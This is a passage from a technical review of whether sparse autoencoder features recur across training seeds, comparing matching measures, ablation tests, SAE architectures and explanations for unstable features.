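so their effects can be no more alike than their activations. The second factor can even be negative for nearly parallel directions. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length one, and let the two features point along u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v. Their cosine is 0.98. But if the later layers ignore u and respond only to v, removing one feature changes the output in exactly the opposite direction from removing the other. Real networks are not linear, so this example shows what is possible rather than how often it happens.

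### Letting one feature correspond to several

One-to-one matching also fails when two runs divide the same inputs differently among their features. Suppose one feature in run A corresponds to two in run B, which have the same direction but are active on different inputs. The matching pairs run A's feature with one of them and leaves the other without its real counterpart.

Suvorikova and colleagues address this with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. They give each feature a weight equal to its energy, the average of its squared coefficient, as a share of the dictionary's total. A transport plan P then records how much of feature j's weight goes to feature k in the other run. Its rows must add up to the weights a in one dictionary and its columns to the weights b in the other. The method chooses the plan that minimizes

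$$\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}\,c_{jk}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,a\otimes b),\qquad c_{jk}=2(1-\rho_{jk})$$

The first sum measures how much the dictionaries disagree under the plan. The second term penalizes plans that concentrate the weight too heavily, which makes the solution unique and easy to compute. If the two features in run B hold 70% and 30% of the original feature's energy, the plan for these three features divides the weight between the two in the same proportion. Their activation similarities with the original are 0.84 and 0.55, so a cut-off of 0.7 on each pair would miss the smaller feature.

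A correspondence can also be lopsided. In two SAEs trained on a very small language model, 98.75% of the weight of a feature for words such as "mom" and "dad" went to a similar feature in the other run, but that weight made up only 54.76% of what the second feature received. The second feature therefore covers nearly everything the first does and much more, which a single similarity score would not show.

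The plan has to send all of a feature's weight to features in the other run, even if none of them resemble it. A large share is therefore evidence of a match only if the cost is low. The costs also depend on the evaluation text. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average cost between the same five SAEs of the small model was 1.028 for stories about animals and 1.054 for stories about families. In three larger models with ten seeds each, Suvorikova and colleagues could not distinguish the difference between topics from zero. They also caution that the shares alone do not show that features have the same meaning or effect.

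### Comparing what happens when a feature is removed

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares effects directly. The experiments use DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders that represent an image as a set of vectors, mostly one per patch, and refine those vectors layer by layer. The test works as follows:

1. Train two SAEs on the same layer from different seeds, and match their features with the Hungarian algorithm using decoder cosines.
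2. Remove a feature by subtracting its coefficient times its direction from every vector at that layer. Run the later layers and record the change in the final output, δ.
3. Restore the original vectors, remove the matched feature in the same way, and record the change δ′. The second SAE computes its own coefficients.
4. Calculate the error over a set of images:

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

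A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. The error is 0 if the changes are identical, 1 if removing the match does nothing, and 4 if removing it has exactly the opposite effect. A change in the right direction but half the size just passes, as does a change of the right size that points about 29° away from the original.

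Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings. The seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. Li then sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched each one with a feature in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. None of the 500 test images were used in training.

| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that passed |
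|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but between 11% and 41% of the pairs with cosines that high failed. Counting pairs by cosine alone would therefore have overstated how many features had the same effect, especially at layer 6. Tightening the bound to 0.1 lowered the pass rate at layer 6 to 7.5%, and loosening it to 0.5 raised the rate to 16.3%.

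The pass rate seems to depend on both the layer and the dictionary size. In a separate setting that Li used to develop the test, with DINOv2 layer 11 and 6,144 features, 41% of pairs passed. That is well below the rate for the smaller dictionary at the same layer and well above the rate for layer 6 with the same dictionary size.

Almost no pair passed in the controls. When the second SAE kept its random initial directions and learned only its encoder and biases, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. None of 4,608 pairs passed when the matches among trained features were shuffled. In two of the settings, Li also trained SAEs on random Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real data. One pair out of 2,560 passed in one of these settings, and none passed in the other.

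These controls show that unrelated features rarely pass by chance. But the Gaussian control compares an SAE trained on real data with one trained on Gaussian data, so it does not measure how often two SAEs would agree if both were trained on data without the structure they assume. A test of applicability needs that rate as its null reference.

Another check moved the encoder rows to different features but left every decoder direction unchanged. The decoder cosines therefore all stayed at 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed. The reverse check changed only the order and scaling of the features, and all 640 pairs passed.

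Li also asked whether pairs failed because one feature had split into several. Replacing the matched feature with a sum of up to eight features from the second SAE added at most five passes in any setting, while a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features added 41 to 62 passes. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures here, though transport may still help with other SAEs.

### Predicting the result more cheaply

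The output test is slow because it reruns the later layers for every feature, so Li tried two faster rules. The cosine rule predicts a pass when the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Each of the three settings had 2,560 pairs, and the rule was wrong for 57, 66 and 86 of them, or at most 3.4%. But at layer 6, where most pairs fail the output test, the rule missed 53 of the 304 that passed.

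The layer rule applies the same error formula to what the two features add at their own layer, before any later processing. This error is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity and r is the size of the match's coefficients relative to those of the original feature. The rule predicts a pass if the result is at most 0.25. For given values of c and ρ, the lowest possible error is 1 − c²ρ², so no pair with a decoder cosine below 0.87 can satisfy the rule, however similar its activations. At a cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51. This explains why 0.7 is too lenient a cut-off for predicting whether two removals have the same effect.

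The layer rule was wrong for only 34, 23 and 34 pairs. Li added it after seeing the main results, which could have biased the comparison in its favor, but it also beat the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features. Its predictions matched the output test's results almost as often as the test's results on two halves of the images matched each other. At DINOv2 layer 6, the rule added 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers.

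For most pairs, the output test adds little once a researcher has compared the features at their own layer. There was one clear exception, a pair with an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on a third set of images. Li suggests screening pairs with the layer rule and running the output test only for edits whose final effect matters.

### What each comparison supports

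High cosine similarity between decoder vectors is evidence that two runs learned nearly the same directions, given a stated cut-off and matching rule. Researchers can compute it for whole dictionaries without evaluation data. It is the right way to test whether a direction recurs, but two similar directions may still have different effects when each is added to a network.

A researcher who wants to use a feature as a detector, or apply its explanation to a feature from another run, needs evidence that the two features have the same activations. Activation similarity provides this evidence for inputs like those in the evaluation set. Transport shares can show that one feature covers only part of what another does, which matters if a detector must not miss cases.

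To show that two features have the same effect, a researcher has to compare outputs, and the result holds only for the edit, inputs and tolerance tested. If two features pass Li's test, removing either one changes the encoder's output in nearly the same way. People might still give the two features different names. Li planned to check this using labelled objects in the images, but the labels could provide names for fewer than one in ten of the sampled features.

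## Sparse autoencoders: how much of the dictionary recurs across seeds

Some researchers hope that SAEs will eventually list every feature a language model uses, which might let them check safety properties such as whether the model will ever lie. That hope assumes there is one correct list. Paulo and Belrose tested the assumption by training SAEs that differed only in their initial weights and counting the features the SAEs shared.

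### Two runs, then nine

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of a middle layer of Pythia 160M, an open language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They shared 42% of their features under the paper's strict rule, which requires both the encoder and the decoder to match. Most features had either a close counterpart in the other SAE or nothing similar there. Paulo and Belrose call the features without a counterpart "orphans".

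They then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of the features in a run still had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly with more runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls towards zero. Some features would therefore probably remain unmatched even with further runs.

Features also recur unevenly. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each other run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would go unmatched in all eight. The actual share was 35%, so the remaining features must recur in an average of roughly 65% of the other runs to bring the overall figure up to 42%. The 42% is therefore a poor guide to how often any particular feature recurs.

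Some orphans are meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then scored how well the explanation predicted when the feature was active. Features that recurred in more runs had better explanations on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words, and the cosine between the two was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful, which is a strong reason not to treat its dictionary as a complete list.

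On Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times larger, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%.

### Dictionary size, sparsity and training length

Paulo and Belrose write that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". On Pythia 160M, they changed only the number of features, and the fraction of features shared across seeds fell as the dictionary grew. The fraction also fell in the Llama result, but that alone would be weak evidence because the model and the dictionary both grew.

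In the figures given earlier from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the share of features that matched across seeds fell as the dictionary grew from 4,096 to 32,768 features, but the number that matched rose from about 3,600 to 17,900. Unless many of these are duplicates, the larger dictionary contained far more repeatable features, along with far more unrepeatable ones.

Allowing more features to be active at once also reduced the overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, where the share of stable features fell from 62% with 32 active features per token to 50% with 80. This is probably because an SAE that can use more features at once has more ways to divide the same activation among them.

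Longer training increased the overlap only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never recurred levelled off at about 8%. This is well below the 35% on Pythia, but the two figures come from different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that "feature absorption" is the main cause of the disagreement between seeds. In absorption, a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for the word "lion" may stop a feature for words beginning with L from firing on that word. Absorption gets worse with longer training, whereas agreement between seeds improves.

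### Why an earlier study found stable features

Before these results, SAEs had looked fairly robust to the choice of seed. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small from two seeds and found that most features in one run had a similar feature in the other.

Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier work used smaller dictionaries, and that it used plain SAEs with an L1 penalty (on the sum of the coefficients) instead of TopK. Size cannot explain much here, because Braun and colleagues' SAEs began with 46,080 features, of which about 26,000 stayed active, making them similar in size to the Pythia ones. The architecture is a better explanation, because Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap on GPT-2 when they trained SAEs with an L1 penalty. Braun and colleagues also used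 a more lenient comparison that ignored the encoder.

Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained to preserve the network's final output, instead of the activations at their own layer, learned quite different features from different seeds. When they also required the activations at later layers to stay close to the originals, the features became similar across seeds again. Evidently, many sets of features could produce the same output, and the extra requirement ruled most of them out.

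### The case that high agreement is possible

Song and colleagues think the pessimism about SAEs has gone too far. They argue that TopK SAEs can learn nearly the same dictionary every time, and they start from a uniqueness argument. Let A be the dictionary, E the encoder, and f a code with at most k active features. Suppose the encoder always recovers the code from the activation it produces, so that E(Af) = f. Two different codes then cannot produce the same activation, because if Af = Af′,

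$$f=E(Af)=E(Af')=f'$$

Hillar and Sommer proved that if two dictionaries both have this property, and both reconstruct a suitable set of data exactly with k features per point, then the dictionaries are identical except for the order and scale of their features.

The difficulty is how much data the theorem needs. For a dictionary of m features, the guarantee requires

$$n=k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

well-chosen data points. With 16 features and k = 3, that is 940,800. With 16,384 features and k = 20, it is more than 10¹³⁰. Real SAEs also never reconstruct their data exactly. The theorem explains how sparsity can make a dictionary unique, but it gives no guarantee for any SAE that people actually train.

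Song and colleagues therefore tested the idea on synthetic data. They made 50,000 points in 8 dimensions, each combining 3 of 16 known directions. The TopK SAE's features had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true directions, compared with 0.63 for a plain SAE. Agreement between runs rose alongside recovery of the true directions and ended at a similar level, even though the data fell far short of what the theorem requires.

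The test favoured TopK in two ways. The researchers gave it the correct value of k, which nobody knows for real data. The true coefficients could also be negative, and a plain SAE needs two opposite features to represent both signs of one direction. The plain SAE had only 16 features for 16 directions, which may explain part of its low score.

Agreement fell when the dictionary was the wrong size:

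| True directions | SAE features | Recovery of true directions | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With the oversized dictionary, each run found nearly all the true directions, yet the runs disagreed noticeably. The recovery score uses only the 80 best matches, while the agreement score includes all 160 features, so surplus features lower only the agreement score. Disagreement across a whole dictionary can therefore mean that it has too many features rather than that it missed the true directions. Without knowing the true directions, though, an analyst couldn't tell which 80 features to keep.

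On real activations, TopK SAEs reached an average cosine between matched features (PW-MCC) of 0.82 for Pythia 160M and 0.79 for the larger Gemma 2 2B. Agreement was higher for features that fired more often. On Pythia, the average was 0.51 for features active on fewer than about 2 tokens per million and 0.96 for those active on more than about 27,000. Pairs with similar directions also tended to have similar explanations (see the previous section).

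These scores show what is achievable rather than typical, because Song and colleagues tried six values of k for each model and reported the one with the highest agreement.

### Comparing an average of 0.80 with a share of 30%

It is tempting to set the 0.80 from Song and colleagues against the 30% from Paulo and Belrose and conclude that one of them must be wrong. But an average cosine and a share of features above a cut-off are different quantities. If a share s of matched pairs have a cosine of at least 0.7, the average M can lie anywhere in the range

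$$0.7\,s\;\le\;M\;\le\;0.7+0.3\,s$$

The average is at its lower limit when the matching pairs only just reach 0.7 and the others are at zero, and it approaches its upper limit when the matching pairs are identical and the others fall just short of 0.7. If 30% of pairs match, the average can be anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.79, while an average of 0.80 can occur with any matching share from a third to 100%.

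The two kinds of figure can look quite different for the same SAEs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues report an average best-match cosine of 0.79 for SAEs on a small Pythia model, but only 64% of the features had a match above 0.7 in both of the other runs.

Still, the choice of measure explains only part of the gap. Song and colleagues also report that, for one pair of TopK SAEs on Pythia, 83% of the matched features had cosines above 0.58. Given the average of 0.82, between 54% and 83% of features must have reached 0.7, well above the 30% for Llama. Some of the remaining difference must come from Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which also compares encoders. Their Llama dictionary was also eight times as large, and they did not choose its settings to maximize agreement.

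### Are TopK or plain SAEs more stable?

The two papers do conflict on whether plain SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that they are, even at the same level of sparsity, but Song and colleagues found the opposite on both of their language models.

This may be because many features in Song and colleagues' plain SAE almost never fired. A feature that never fires gets little or no training signal, so it may stay close to its random starting direction and have no counterpart in another run. PW-MCC still includes it in the average. If half the features in a plain SAE were dead and matched at about 0.15, as unrelated directions might, while the live half matched at 0.80, the overall average would be about 0.48, close to the 0.47 that Song and colleagues report for Pythia.

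Two later studies support this explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues compared architectures on GPT-2 with a training method that revives dead features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, counted only live features and compared architectures on a wider range of models, five of which appear below. Plain SAEs did much better than the other architectures in both studies.

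| Study | Measure | TopK | Plain (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Pythia 160M | Average cosine, all features | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Song and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Average cosine, all features | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Share recurring in at least 95% of runs, all features | 52% | 81% |
| Delisle and Tan, five models | Share with a match in another run, live features only | 47–66% | 78–85% |

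Counting only live features can overstate how much of an SAE's dictionary recurs when most of its features have died. An SAE in which 80% of 1,000 live features recur has fewer recurring features than one in which 50% of 3,000 do. The GPT-2 comparison avoids this problem because it covers the whole dictionary. Only 0.3% of the plain SAE's features almost never recurred, so very few can have been dead. Plain SAEs therefore seem to be more stable than TopK SAEs as long as their features stay alive. Rescoring Song and colleagues' SAEs on live features alone would test this directly.

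Plain SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs, but they reconstruct less accurately at similar sparsity. On GPT-2, the plain SAE explained 83% of the variance with about 62 active features per token, while TopK explained 89% with 64. At nearly equal reconstruction, about 86%, 76% of the plain SAE's features were stable, compared with 62% of TopK's, but the plain SAE used 91 active features per token and TopK used 32.

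### How a penalty on coefficients breaks ties

Delisle and Tan explain why an L1 penalty would make features more repeatable. Suppose an SAE has to represent a signal along a single direction v. It can use one feature that points along v, or it can use two features that lean away from v on opposite sides:

$$d_{\pm}=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u,\qquad v=\frac{d_++d_-}{2\cos\theta}$$

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. The components along u cancel, so both options reconstruct the signal perfectly. Training a TopK SAE favors neither option as long as the SAE has active features to spare. Since u is arbitrary, each seed can learn a different pair. At θ = 60°, if two runs use perpendicular choices of u, the cosine between a feature from one run and a feature from the other is only 0.25 in absolute value.

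An L1 penalty breaks the tie in favour of the single feature that points along v. That feature needs a coefficient of 1, while the coefficients of the pair add up to 1/cos θ, which is 2 at 60°. The penalty pushes training towards the single feature whatever the seed.

To test this, Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs. On GPT-2, the share of features with a match rose from 46% to 57%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. On Pythia 1.4B, a stronger penalty raised it from 63% to 79%. Reconstruction became slightly worse, with unexplained variance rising from 22.8% to 23.4%, excluding the one direction that dominates this model's activations. These experiments isolate the effect of the penalty better than a comparison between architectures does, and show that some of the disagreement among TopK SAEs comes from ties that a better objective can remove.

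At the highest penalty on Pythia 1.4B, 93% of features had a match, but only about 8 were active per token and the SAE left more than half of the same variance unexplained. This SAE had the highest agreement but described the activations worst, so agreement alone is a poor basis for choosing an SAE.

### Stability at three levels of sparsity

Lim and colleagues measured how stability changes with k, then asked whether an analyst could predict it without restarts. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M at each of three values of k. Every run used 8,192 features, a billion tokens and the same data order.

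| Active features per token (k) | Stable features (matched in both other runs) | Features that fired often enough to analyse |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64% | 97% |
| 128 | 56% | 89% |
| 256 | 3% | 21% |

Dead features explain only part of the collapse at k = 256. About 69% of the features in that dictionary never fired, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. Lowering the cut-off to suit the dictionary did not eliminate the gap.

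One possible reason is that k = 256 is barely sparse for this model, since the SAE can use 256 features to reconstruct an activation with only 512 dimensions. The assumption that each activation is a sum of a few directions then places little restriction on the solution, so the results from different seeds can differ far more. In that case, the low agreement would correctly indicate that the method no longer suits the data at this setting. But so many dead features may also mean that training went badly, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two causes.

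Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the shared data order may have made the runs easier to match. Delisle and Tan's results suggest the effect is small. On GPT-2, 46.6% of TopK features had a match when the seed changed both the initial weights and the data order, and 45.8% when it changed only the weights, though the two figures come from slightly different samples of live features.

### Predicting stability from a single run

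Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability in a single run. They calculated six statistics for each feature: how often it fires, how strongly it fires, how much the reconstruction worsens without it, the size of its encoder row, its encoder bias, and its crowding, which is the average cosine between the feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They then trained a simple classifier to tell stable features from unstable ones.

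Lim and colleagues scored the classifier by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stable feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. At k = 64 the classifier reached 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. They left out features that matched in only one of the other two runs, which made the task easier than sorting the whole dictionary.

The weak result for frequency seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who found that frequent features agree much better. This may be because the studies included different features. Lim and colleagues dropped any feature that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. In Song and colleagues' data, every feature in the two groups with the lowest agreement fired less often than that. Agreement may be lower for very rare features but depend little on frequency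 among the rest.

The classifier also worked on SAEs that were not in its training data. The table compares its score on three other models with the score of a classifier trained on each model's own features.

| Model | Classifier from Pythia 70M | Classifier trained on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.772 | 0.823 |

These scores depend on rescaling each statistic to suit the new model, a step that requires no restarts. Without rescaling, the score on GPT-2 fell to 0.414, worse than guessing, because one statistic varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia 70M. The classifier also transferred poorly between stages of training. A classifier trained on SAEs at 50 million tokens scored only about 0.70 on the same SAEs at a billion tokens.

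### Why crowded features recur more

Crowding was the best single predictor of recurrence, with an AUROC of 0.816. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They thought every seed would have to find an isolated direction, while different seeds could learn different directions in a crowded region.

Lim and colleagues compared when features fired to check whether crowded features matched across dictionaries only because they had more chances of landing near something. At k = 64, the activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with its second-best match was at most 0.03. In the most crowded regions, the correlation between matched features was even higher, at 0.95. The matches were therefore real counterparts and not just nearby directions. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded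 regions may hold important concepts that many features represent in every run, while isolated features are more often accidents of initialization.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier synthetic experiment, in which features crowded into a single plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The number of dimensions may explain the difference. Twenty directions in a plane can largely replace one another, but twenty similar directions in 512 dimensions can each still have a distinct component that responds to different inputs. The crowding score does not distinguish these two cases, so it could be misleading for a model whose features do lie in a few planes.

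The classifier can help an analyst decide which features of a familiar kind of SAE to trust first, but it cannot replace restarts as a test of whether the method applies. Getting its labels still requires training several SAEs. AUROC also measures only how well the classifier ranks features within a dictionary, so it can be well above chance even when almost no features recur. At k = 256, where 3% of features were stable, a classifier trained on that dictionary's own labels had an AUROC of 0.708.

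## What the features that fail to recur are

A feature that fails to recur across restarts could be noise, a direction left over from one run's starting weights that corresponds to nothing in the model. It could also be a real feature that the other runs missed, or an arbitrary axis within a subspace that every run finds. An analyst should discard noise, keep a real feature, and interpret a subspace with arbitrary axes only as a whole.

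### Recurrence rates over 96 runs

Most of the evidence comes from Gerasimov and colleagues. Their 96 TopK SAEs were trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. They took one run as the anchor and calculated the recurrence rate of each of its features over the other N = 95 runs:

$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

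e⁽⁰⁾ is a decoder direction in the anchor run, and e⁽ᵏ⁾ is one in run k. A feature counts as stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, a stable feature has a match in at least 91 runs and an unstable feature in at most four.

The average rate was about 0.75, but the distribution had a tall peak near 1 and a smaller one near 0. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, so the other 38% must have averaged about 0.6. (The paper's comparison of layers gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size.) Chance alone would not produce two peaks, because if every feature had the same 0.75 probability of a match in each run, about 95% of the rates would lie between 0.66 and 0.84.

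### What unstable features contribute

If unstable features are noise, removing them should do little harm. Gerasimov and colleagues set the coefficients of randomly chosen features to zero and measured the damage to the reconstruction. They also fed the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still made little difference, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

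This shows that unstable features contribute little on average, but a real feature for a rare surname would also contribute little when averaged over ordinary text.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Stable features were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have an automatic explanation that perfectly predicted which passages would activate them. Among explanations that predicted reasonably well, "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable from their explanations alone.

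A feature that responds to words beginning with "Tro" tracks a real pattern in the text, which suggests that it is not pure noise. This evidence is weak, because SAEs trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2 also produced features with good explanations.

### Real features that some runs miss

Paulo and Belrose found interpretable orphans on Pythia, so single runs do miss interpretable features. One possible reason is that the dictionary is too small. Song and colleagues simulated data with 800 true features in ten equal groups, some much more common than others, and trained an SAE with only 80 features. The number of SAE features representing a group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power of 1.4. By that rule, the most common group gets about 38 SAE features and the rarest, a tenth as common, gets one or two. Each group has 80 true features, so two runs could correctly represent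 different features from the same rare group.

If lack of room were the main cause, larger dictionaries should have a smaller share of unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this share in three models, and the table shows results for the earliest and latest layers they tested in each.

| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
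| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

The share fell with dictionary size in the early layers and rose in the late ones. Too small a dictionary may therefore explain some of the instability in early layers, but something else must explain it in late ones.

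Runs can also miss features because the fitting method is weak. On the vision model CLIP, the method of Choi and colleagues, which solves for each input's coefficients separately, learned about 9,000 features that matched across seeds, compared with about 4,000 for a plain SAE of the same size. This suggests that better fitting can make thousands more directions repeatable. But the method also penalizes similar features that are active together, so it may be choosing consistently among equally good solutions as well as avoiding poor ones.

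Gerasimov and colleagues combined runs to recover what single runs miss:

1. Pool the features of several SAEs, leaving out any feature whose cosine with one already in the pool is 0.7 or higher.
2. Estimate the recurrence rate of each pooled feature across the source SAEs.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 features with the highest rates.
4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and explained about as much variance. Its feature explanations scored slightly higher (0.85 against 0.82), though it did slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information from the model. After the same brief training, an SAE built from the least recurrent features reconstructed worse than one that started from random weights.

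Pooling helps because a feature with a recurrence rate of 0.75 is missing from a quarter of runs. Pooling requires training several SAEs, so it does not show that a single run could be as stable without reconstructing less accurately. The brief training also lowered the recurrence rates of some features. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less repeatable directions can help reconstruction, which pure noise would not do.

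### Different axes for the same subspace

Some concepts take more than one dimension to represent. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week in a circle, and colours, ages and temperatures along other curved shapes. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output changed smoothly too, so the shape affects the model's output.

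Suppose a concept forms a circle in a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with four features that point north, east, south and west. It needs four because coefficients cannot be negative. Another SAE might use northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest. For a point on the circle 20° north of east, the two descriptions are

$$0.94\,E+0.34\,N\;=\;0.91\,NE+0.42\,SE$$

Both sets are exact and use two active features. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, even an L1 penalty has the same average value for both sets. Neither set is more correct, though every run finds the same plane.

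Each of these features points 45° away from its nearest neighbours in the other run, a cosine of 0.71, which the usual cut-off would still count as a match. But in four dimensions, every axis from one run can have a cosine of only 0.5 with every axis from the other, and in hundreds of dimensions the best match can be far worse. Rotated axes are therefore a more plausible cause of unstable features in large subspaces than in a plane. In the earlier synthetic experiment, the learned features that seldom recurred must have left wide gaps in their plane or pointed partly out of it.

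Bhalla and colleagues describe another source of ambiguity, which they call "tiling". An SAE may learn many features that each cover a short stretch of a curve, instead of a few that combine to reach every point on it. Different runs can then divide the curve in different places, much as k-means runs can split a round group of points in any direction. They found that SAEs tend to mix the two solutions, and argue that different dictionaries can be equally valid descriptions of the same shape.

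To test whether unstable features share a subspace, Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions they occupy. They put the features' directions into a matrix and calculated its effective rank from the singular values σ:

$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k\log q_k\Big),\qquad q_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

The effective rank of a set of features is r if they spread evenly over r dimensions and don't extend into any others. For sets of equal size, the effective rank was about 620 for stable features and 450 to 500 for unstable ones, out of GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

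They then found that the leading directions of one run's unstable features captured almost as much of another run's unstable features as the other run's own leading directions did. A simple classifier given only a feature's direction identified unstable features in a new run about as well as in the run it was trained on, with an F1 score of roughly 0.7. F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms, and calling every feature unstable would score about 0.2 at most.

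Unstable features thus tend to lie in the same part of the activation space in every run. But sharing 450 dimensions is a much weaker finding than sharing a plane. The comparison of leading directions had no random baseline, and 450 random directions would capture about 59% of any set of features. Noise could also gather in the same region if it followed the overall shape of GPT-2's activations. The region may consist of many small subspaces like the circle of weekdays, but showing this would require dividing its features into small groups whose members mix only with each other, as researchers have done with ICA components.

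Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic experiment does not prove that shared subspaces explain every unstable feature in a real model. It does show that a subspace can contain real features even when the SAE's axes within it look arbitrary. The researchers selected data points on which exactly one unstable feature was active, added the SAE's reconstruction error to that feature's direction, and clustered the results. The cluster centers were much closer to the true directions in the plane than the SAE's features had been, so the true features were recoverable from the data, though the procedure relied on knowing how many to look for.

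### Evidence from features that do match

A shared subspace could also make an unstable feature look stable, because the other run may merely have a direction near it, as northeast is near east. Lim and colleagues found evidence against this. Activation correlations were strong for the best match and almost absent for the second-best.

This is good evidence because, in the compass example, east is equally close to northeast and southeast, so its activations would correlate equally with both, between 0.59 and 0.76 depending on how often the concept occurs. A strong best match with an unrelated second-best match is a very different pattern. Lim and colleagues also randomly rotated the other run's whole dictionary, which preserves how crowded it is but destroys any real correspondence, and found that no feature then had a match above 0.7.

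The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Lim and colleagues tested features that match, while the subspace account of Gerasimov and colleagues concerns features that do not. Most stable features can be genuine counterparts even if unstable ones are arbitrary axes.

Lim and colleagues found that unstable features tend to be far from their neighbours, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues found them concentrated in fewer dimensions. Both can be true, because the first finding depends on each feature's ten nearest neighbours, while the second depends on the effective rank of the whole set. For example, a thousand directions spread evenly over 450 dimensions would share a subspace and still be far apart. Computing both measures on the same SAEs would test this explanation.

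A more direct test would check whether the other run's features can together replace an unstable one. Li ran a similar test, replacing a removed feature with a weighted sum of all of the other SAE's features, but few of the failed pairs then passed. That test would also miss rotated axes. In the compass example, the best weighted sum of the diagonal features lowers the error in reproducing the contribution of "east" from 0.93 to 0.43. The error stays above Li's limit of 0.25 because the diagonal features switch on and off at different points of the circle. Comparing the combined contribution of each whole group would avoid this problem.

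### When only one dictionary fits

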